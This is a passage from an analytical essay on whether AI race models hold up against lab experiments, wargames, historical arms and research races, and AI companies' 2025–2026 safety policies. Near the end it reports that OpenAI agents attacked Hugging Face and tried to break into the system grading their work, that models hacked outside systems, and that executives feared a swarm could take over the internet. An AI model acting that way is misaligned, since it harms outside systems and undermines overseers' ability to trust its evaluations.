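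The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a little in every round: 1 unit each if both were Safe, 2 each if both were Unsafe, and 2.4 for an Unsafe player against 0.6 for a Safe rival. Unsafe moves became dangerous only at the end, when a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was

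maximum risk × (Unsafe moves / all moves),

and the maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk. A loser faced none and kept its small earnings.

Choosing Unsafe always earns a player more in the current round. Over a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect 68 × (1 − maximum risk) each. If players had to choose either Safe or Unsafe for the whole race, everyone choosing Unsafe would be the only equilibrium below a maximum risk of about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, either everyone choosing Safe or everyone choosing Unsafe could be an equilibrium, and above 92% only everyone choosing Safe would be. The equilibria in Fudenberg and Koh's model change in the same order as the hazard rises.

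Fernández Domingos and Han also let simulated players copy a rival's last move and imitate successful strategies, as in Han's earlier model of AI developers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives that earlier model's predictions for its main settings. The table compares these predictions with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Units each if both always Safe | Units each if both always Unsafe | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves people made |
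|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses, that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's attitude to risk would predict how often they chose it. The results supported neither. People chose Unsafe almost equally often at 60% and 90%. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points, but the model predicts a difference of 96 points. To measure attitudes to risk, each participant chose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

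The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than the others. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex. The groups were recruited in different months, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the gap may have little to do with risk.

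The model fits these results only if its players are almost indifferent to money. In the best-fitting version, a player that compares its strategy with one earning 20 more units switches 55% of the time, whereas in the main version it would switch almost every time.

### Does falling behind make people take risks?

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Exploratory analyses like this can suggest hypotheses, but they are weaker evidence than tests of predictions registered in advance, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

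The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the regression that includes interactions between the factors but leaves out first-round choices, the coefficient is 0.64, so a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.9. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the rate to about 65%. The effect is clear in all four of the main regressions that include it. In the preregistered regression on attitudes to risk, it is smaller (the odds rise by a third) and borderline (p = 0.057). That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so it attributes less of the behavior to the rival's previous move.

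The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. If falling behind drives people to take risks, players who are ahead should choose Unsafe less often. In the two simpler regressions they chose it slightly more often, though neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. In the two that allow interactions, the effect depends on what had just happened. Adding up the coefficients of the one without first-round choices gives these figures:

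| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an Unsafe move for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | × 0.79 |
| Only the rival Unsafe | × 0.96 |
| Only the participant Unsafe | × 1.23 |
| Both Unsafe | × 1.28 |

Only the first row clearly fits the title, and its result is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). It becomes barely significant (p = 0.048) when the regression includes each person's first move, and is borderline (p = 0.064) in the registered regression. The estimates in the other rows combine several uncertain coefficients, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

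People reacted to a rival's Unsafe move at least as strongly when they had also chosen Unsafe, and so lost no ground, as when they had chosen Safe and lost half a step. This looks more like copying than catching up, even if "falling behind" is read more charitably as losing ground in the last round rather than trailing overall.

The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's willingness to take risks, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals. The leaders therefore include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start, which could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, found that people often take more risks when their chance of winning is low. The idea in the title is therefore plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it, and Fernández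 Domingos and Han warn against interpreting their coefficients as causal effects. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose Unsafe least often. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was closest to the human rate of 56%. Three of Google's smaller models (Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite) chose Unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time.

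People and GPT-5.4-nano played differently despite similar averages. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move from the player's last move, the rival's last move, the player's lead, the maximum risk and the round number. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

People also played in more varied ways than the models. A program that groups similar games found eleven common patterns of play, and the human participants' games included all eleven. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fit one of three.

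Several of the language models responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of choosing Unsafe fell from 100% to 54% over the same range. In this respect, these models played more like the calculating actors of formal theory than the human participants did.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. Most AI race models predict that adding rivals makes players more reckless, but neither language model's play changed steadily with the number of players. This result is very weak evidence against the prediction, because adding a player also changed the payoffs and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

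There are good reasons not to treat any of these players as stand-ins for an AI company. Changing the prompt's description of the executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the boldest raised language models' Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. A company's caution depends on its staff, investors and past decisions, which are much harder to change than a sentence in a prompt. Having a language model play against copies of itself also removes differences between rivals, which matter in the 2013 model when one team is more hostile than another.

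It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model outside the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may well do better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they do.

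### The Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as the US and Chinese governments and as large technology companies. In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its AI research effort, part of which it can keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours.

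*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included students, think-tank staff, insurers and employees of AI companies, and they usually played in groups of eight to twelve. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

When companies' research was public, they almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves until the end. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. Supporters of MAIM hope the threat of such sabotage will be enough to make carrying it out unnecessary. The attacks show that deterrence failed in those games, but a facilitator would find it much harder to notice when a team held back because it feared an attack.

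Teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team broke the agreement. Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. That fits the criticism that a government's goals depend on who is in office.

The designers built some of these patterns into the game. They wrote the rules to make companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so a race between companies is partly an assumption rather than a finding. After an agreement, the facilitator secretly asks each team whether it will comply or try to defect, which makes cheating an explicit option. Many agreements also come in the last turns, when a team that cheats doesn't have to fear a later race, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

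The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They worked partly from memory, because facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

The players were also unrepresentative of decision makers. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth and were already interested in AI strategy or risk. Of the 35 games played at least partly in person, 34 took place in Europe or the United States and one in Singapore. Players representing the Chinese government and its technology company usually planned together like a single actor, while those representing American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. Given who was playing, this pattern may reflect how Westerners picture China more than how Chinese companies behave.

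### From players to companies and states

Players respond to what their rivals do, and this is the finding most likely to apply outside the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that researchers often see the same reciprocity in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so it doesn't depend on this sample or on the AI story. The finding favours models in which developers can react over time, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, over models in which each developer chooses its level of safety once. Reciprocity can increase safety as well as reduce it, because a Safe move makes a Safe reply more likely. However, participants saw every move immediately, whereas an AI lab can hide its progress for months.

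The weak response to risk counts against models in which behaviour changes sharply once a hazard passes some threshold. But raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cost a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time only about 34 pence on average, and someone who ignores a loss that small might still respond to the possible destruction of a company. The setback also hurt only the winner, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a catastrophe that would harm both sides, which many AI race models are about.

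Each online participant played only one race, so most probably had as little practice at such choices as the heads of government Jervis described. Company leaders have more time, more advice and more money at stake, but they have no experience of an AI catastrophe to learn from. The participants may therefore resemble company leaders in their inexperience.

A person playing alone is also a unitary actor by definition, so the two-player experiment can't test the unitary-actor assumption. The teams in Intelligence Rising at least had to argue among themselves. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) suggests that discussion within a team could matter. It compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The teams and the models broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions. The models'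 choices also depended on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or had the model simulate the team's discussion first.

Laboratory experiments are better at exposing a weak assumption than at confirming that companies or states will behave as a model predicts. If a model is meant to describe anyone who faces certain payoffs, it counts against the model when volunteers given those payoffs behave differently. A modeller can reply that the model applies only to organisations with expert staff and a great deal to lose, but then correct predictions about volunteers can't count in its favour either.

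## Did earlier arms races and research races follow the models?

Most AI race models combine the claim that rivals respond to each other with the claim that competition makes them less careful. Governments, companies and scientists have run races with far more at stake than a laboratory game, and these races, some of them now over, provide evidence on both claims. Evidence on the first comes mainly from military budgets, and evidence on the second comes from scientific publishing.

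### Richardson's equations

The best-known model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, says that Richardson published an early version in 1919, but that it reached a wide audience only in 1960. If x is country A's stock of arms and y is country B's, the equations are

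dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the speed at which A's arms grow. A arms faster the more arms B has (k) and slower the more arms it already has (a, which Richardson called fatigue). The constant g is a grievance that would make A arm even if B had no arms. In B's equation, l, b and h play the same roles.

Suppose B adds one unit of arms for good. A eventually responds by adding k/a units, and B responds to each of those by adding l/b units. One extra unit therefore comes back to B as kl/(ab) units. If that is less than one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the race settles down. The condition for stability is

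ab > kl.

If two identical countries have k = 1, a = 2 and g = 10, growth stops when x − 2x + 10 = 0, so each settles at 10 units. An extra unit in one country leads the other to add half a unit, which leads the first to add only a quarter of a unit. If k rises to 3 for both, that quarter becomes 2.25 units, and both stocks grow without limit. Each stock grows at a rate of 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 when both countries have 10 units, and at 30 when both have 20.

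One country can prevent this by reacting less strongly to the other's arms. If A's k is 3 but B's l stays at 1, kl is 3 and ab is 4, so the race settles at 50 units for A and 30 for B, both higher than in the first example.

Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". But Smith notes that the economist Michael Intriligator derived similar equations in 1975 from the best strategies for a nuclear war. So even a good fit to the data wouldn't show whether leaders had calculated or merely reacted.

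### What military budgets showed

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of Europe's two rival alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. Smith points out that pressures inside each country could also have produced this growth, as could both sides responding to a third.

A better test forecasts a country's spending from its own past budgets, then checks whether adding its rival's past budgets improves the forecast. *Arms Race Modeling* applied this kind of test to twelve rivalries that researchers commonly describe as arms races. In most of them, each government's own past budgets predicted its spending, and adding its rival's budgets did not detectably improve the forecast.

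Later work has given the equations little support. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of a stable relationship between rivals' spending, but that a country's arms in one period very strongly predict its arms in the next. Results for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War depend heavily on how researchers set up the equations. The equations fit India and Pakistan better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons.

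These tests could miss some real reactions. A government that expects its rival to buy bombers may respond before the bombers appear in the rival's budget. Spending is also a poor measure of military strength, and researchers can choose among so many measures, periods and control variables that they may keep searching until they confirm what they already believed. The results still count against models in which each side adjusts year by year to what the other does, but they count less against the idea that rivalry keeps budgets generally high, which Richardson's constant g could represent.

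### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. That November, US intelligence officially estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives these figures in a chapter of a CIA collection, Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

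Estimates of the Soviet force then fell, though unevenly. In August 1960 the US Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA expected a number in between. In September 1961 a new estimate, based on photographs from the new CORONA satellites and reports from the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented. The United States had been ahead all year, and probably since 1959.

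Misperception explains the false alarm well. Soviet secrecy left analysts with little evidence, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles. According to Kaplan, the figure of 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers. Analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces and cities, and calculated that it would need about 500 bombers to do so. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force Intelligence applied the same number to ICBMs. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their estimates of the ICBM force were more accurate.

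The errors also matched the interests of the organisations making the estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large American missile programme, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, its rivals for funding, gave the lowest. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, worked for Convair, which made America's Atlas missile. Symington was a Democrat with presidential ambitions and a critic of President Eisenhower's defence policy.

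A rational planner might still have prepared for more missiles than the evidence suggested. If having one missile too few is nine times as bad as having one too many, a government should prepare for a Soviet force so large that there is only a 10% chance the real force is larger. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* says analysts sometimes leaned towards the worst plausible case for this reason, although weighing the two errors was a job for policymakers. If policymakers then add their own safety margin to an estimate that already contains one, the government allows for the same risk twice.

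Correcting the mistake didn't stop the American build-up. In Richardson's first example, a country that wrongly believes its rival has 50 units aims for (50 + 10)/2 = 30 of its own, and goes back to 10 once it learns the truth. The United States instead had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 submarine-based launchers by 1967, according to *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), a speech by Robert McNamara, then secretary of defence. McNamara argued that security meant assuming a "worst plausible case", and said that 400 of the more than 2,200 weapons on alert, if delivered, could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Some of the surplus was insurance against a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union had by then deployed more missiles of its own. But misperception can't explain why building continued for years after the correction. Worst-case planning and the momentum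 of existing programmes explain it better.

The clearest lapse in safety in this race was on the Soviet side, which really was behind. On 24 October 1960 a new ICBM exploded on its launch pad and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, along with many engineers and soldiers. Moscow announced that he had died in an air crash. Accounts that emerged decades later describe technicians working on a fully fuelled rocket because Nedelin wanted it launched quickly.

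### A bomb project without its original rival

The United States started the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany soon had a uranium programme. But early in 1942, months before the US Army took charge of the American effort, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

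Allied leaders did not learn how far behind Germany was until late 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, wrote in his 1947 memoir *Alsos* that the papers showed Germany had no bomb and little prospect of getting one soon. The American bomb project continued at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb on 16 July and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

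A rational model explains those last months better if it includes the war with Japan. A model of a race against Germany can't explain them, and neither can misperception. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan, so their reason for wanting it no longer depended on German progress. Some officials also expected the bomb to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union.

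Momentum helps to explain why so few people reconsidered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944 because the German threat had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. In a 1985 essay he said that his colleagues had stayed because they were curious about the science, hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Officials also had careers to protect, and James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the costly project failed. Fear of being blamed for waste can give a rational official a reason to continue a project, even though the money already spent shouldn't influence a rational government.

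Haste made the first atomic test less careful, even though no rival was close to building a bomb. Forecasters expected the best weather for the test between 18 and 21 July, but President Truman wanted a result before he met Stalin at Potsdam. The test went ahead on 16 July after a night of thunderstorms, and fallout reached inhabited parts of New Mexico.

Caution also saved the project time on one occasion. At the Hanford plutonium works, engineers from the chemical company DuPont insisted on space for about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists thought necessary. When the first large reactor started up in September 1944, an unexpected by-product stopped the chain reaction. The extra tubes let the reactor reach full power without a rebuild. Most AI race models assume that precautions slow a developer down, but that is true at best on average.

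### Speed and quality in structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) is the closest direct test of whether competitors trade quality for speed, and it measures care, which neither historical case does. It studies structural biologists, who compete to be the first to work out and publish a protein's three-dimensional shape. Its model is similar to an AI race model. Scientists can't see a rival's progress, and waiting improves the work but raises the risk that a rival will publish first. The most important proteins attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will study them with the least care.

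Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on technical quality. Their main sample contains 20,434 newly solved proteins. To estimate each protein's importance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts known in advance, such as the protein's type and how many papers already mentioned it. They counted a project as a race if a second team had already submitted the same structure by the time the archive released the first one.

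Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted importance and found that the more important ones were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Controlling for the proteins' size and complexity, in case important ones are harder to study, reduced the quality difference by only about a tenth.

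The best evidence that competition lowered quality comes from comparing scientists with different career rewards. Publicly funded structural-genomics groups set out to map as many proteins as possible, and published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. The quality of their structures was about 0.26 standard deviations lower for more important proteins than for less important ones, while the gap for other laboratories was about 0.65. The structural-genomics groups also spent slightly longer on important proteins, whereas the other laboratories spent less time on them. The difference between the two quality gaps, about 0.4 standard deviations, is an estimate of the effect of competition if the extra difficulty of important proteins is the same for both kinds of scientist.

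A more direct comparison gives weaker evidence, because protein structures that were actually in a race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the rest, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which their count of races captures poorly. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with similar proteins from other species, and found that the extra competition went with lower quality. But this method assumes that human proteins would otherwise be equally well studied, and nobody can fully check that.

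A survey experiment avoids some of these problems. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told them that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Their planned quality checks were only 3.4% lower, although cuts in the most important checks, such as repeating key experiments, were somewhat larger. A wider survey of 8,237 scientists found similar effects in most other fields. These are stated plans, and scientists may not like to admit cutting corners.

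This can happen even when the winner doesn't take the whole prize. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. This makes the protein evidence more relevant to AI companies, since several of them can profit from similar models. However, a poor protein structure is easier to fix than a catastrophe. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the structures again, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

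### Why competition didn't make flying more dangerous

In 1978 the United States began to let airlines compete freely on fares and routes. Critics feared that airlines would cut maintenance to save money, but the economist Nancy Rose, reviewing the evidence in 1992, found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that passengers' risk of death worldwide fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

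Airlines competed on price, but the safety rules stayed in place. The US aviation regulator could still ground an aircraft or an airline, so no company could win customers by skipping the required checks. A crash also hurts the airline quickly, through lost passengers and higher insurance costs, and pilots who take risks endanger themselves too. Near misses are common enough to learn from, and since 1976 crews have been able to report them confidentially to a system run by NASA. Independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, so every airline can learn from one company's failure.

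Financial pressure still mattered. Rose had found earlier that less profitable airlines, especially smaller ones, tended to have more accidents. The worst recent failure came from a race between manufacturers. Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320 in 2010, and Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A new flight-control system had relied on a single sensor, and the regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had pressured Boeing's staff to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

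### Which features decide whether a race lowers care?

How much a competitor gains by finishing first matters more than whether it has rivals. Structural-genomics groups took more time over important proteins because they had little to gain from beating anyone. This supports the most consistent result of the AI race models, that restraint is easier when getting ahead brings a smaller advantage.

Competitors may take less care even when care is measured. The Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores, yet competing scientists still let quality slip. Aviation regulators can go beyond measurement and ground unsafe aircraft, but the 737 MAX shows that using this power depends heavily on knowing what the manufacturer has done.

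Competition can even make companies more careful if failures are frequent and the careless company soon suffers for them, as an airline does after a crash. A rushed protein structure mostly harms later scientists, so the team that produced it has less reason to be careful. AI developers have no past catastrophe to learn from, but they could learn from smaller accidents if companies reported them and somebody could act on the reports.

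The survey also supports Scharre's warning that merely believing in a race can make people less careful. Hill and Stein told some biologists about a rival they had made up, and those biologists planned to finish six months sooner, with slightly fewer checks.

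## Has the AI race so far gone as the models predict?

We can check two predictions against AI companies' safety policies, release dates and testing reports. The first, from the 2013 model, is that when capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. The second, from many race models, is that no developer slows down on its own.

By late 2026 the leading developers were close in model ability. On 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of model ability kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). Three weeks later, the firm put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's newest model (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

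### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers have stated in advance how they might respond to a careless rival. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Under a looser condition in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google's adoption of the rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

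This resembles *Strategic Preemption*, where the shared loss cancels out. Suppose one unguarded model would make an attack 10% likely in a given year. If every other model is well guarded, OpenAI's safeguards prevent that entire 10% risk. But if a rival's unguarded model is already available and just as useful to attackers, dropping OpenAI's safeguards might raise the risk by only half a percentage point.

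OpenAI's last condition should keep developers from repeatedly undercutting one another. If three developers all have safeguards of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and one drops to 0.5, the other two could go down to just above 0.5 but no further. In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams keep undercutting one another until doing so no longer benefits them. The least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. A company would also have to judge its rival's safeguards from outside, at a time when it would benefit from finding them weak. Lebow found motivated bias under those conditions.

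Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Under Version 3, released in February 2026, the company no longer commits to this unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, February 2026). According to Time, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That condition is hard to apply when the lead changes within weeks, and if two companies followed the same rule and each believed the other was ahead, neither would have to delay.

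OpenAI's clause describes what the company might do, so it is weak evidence until OpenAI uses it. Anthropic's revision is closer to an action, because the company gave up an existing commitment and one of its leaders cited competition as a reason.

### Shorter tests and more frequent releases

The best evidence that competition has reduced care comes from OpenAI in 2025. Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that staff and outside testers were given days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Criddle's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, which is plausible for routine checks but less so for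 abilities that took people two months to find.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (April 2025) treated this as part of a pattern. Google said it had tested the model before release, so the delay shows that the company was less open, but not necessarily that it tested less.

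Google's releases have since become much more frequent. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every twelve days. This pace is consistent with a race, but we can infer little about safety from it. A company that spends six weeks testing each model can still release one every twelve days if it tests several at once. Small, frequent releases may even be safer than large, rare ones, because testers have fewer new abilities to look for each time.

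More worryingly, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times revealed on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The race models predict this behaviour from a developer in a close race. But executives can ignore a warning for other reasons, such as believing it is wrong.

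### Models that developers held back

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of an OpenAI model that anyone would be able to download and run. He said it needed more safety tests, since OpenAI couldn't take it back after release. The model came out on 5 August. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have time to fix them first.

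These cases contradict the crudest prediction, that a developer in a race releases every model as soon as it works. (The June withdrawal of two Anthropic models and the limited release of GPT-5.6 are different, because the US government forced the first and requested the second.) These cases are weaker evidence about the race to build more capable AI, because a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to write code and run experiments. It gives up revenue but little of its technical lead.

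Holding back a release could even make a general slowdown harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, firms find pacing harder to sustain the longer their newest models stay hidden. Withholding a model to protect the public can therefore leave rivals less sure of one another, unless outside evaluators report what each company has.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies, he writes, almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that a race to the bottom also exists.

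The 2013 model is consistent with this if precautions slow teams down less than it assumes. In the earlier example of five teams with no information, the race to the bottom would disappear if careful companies attracted enough good staff to make up 60% of the speed they lost. Nobody has measured this effect, and Amodei's evidence is his own experience as the head of a company that recruits on its reputation for safety. He also admits a tension in the strategy, because a company has most influence over others when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field.

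### From a staff petition to an accord

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. They warned that automated AI research might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, as the race models predict. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

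They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to do so. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government became involved.

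Amodei went further on the weekend of 12 September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since roughly the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, provided companies spent it on alignment.

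His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees so they could check whether the company kept its promises. The second step was common standards and limits on speed across companies in democratic countries, which would require the industry to act together and in some cases need government support to be legal. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be verified.

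Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within twenty-four hours, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman backed deliberate pacing and outside scrutiny, and said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July statement, had already named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the leaders who publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

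Governments were less receptive. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that President Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's government promoted cooperation and objected to treating AI governance as a contest that China must not win. China's position fits the spiral described earlier, but a government that intended to race would also have good reason to say the same.

Two weeks later Trump hosted the companies at the White House. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

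The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out. Companies should

1. monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models don't hack other systems;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
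4. have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text allows that laws or regulations might follow, but it creates no new legal requirements, and none of its four layers mentions a limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu contrasts Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated its goal as already achieved.

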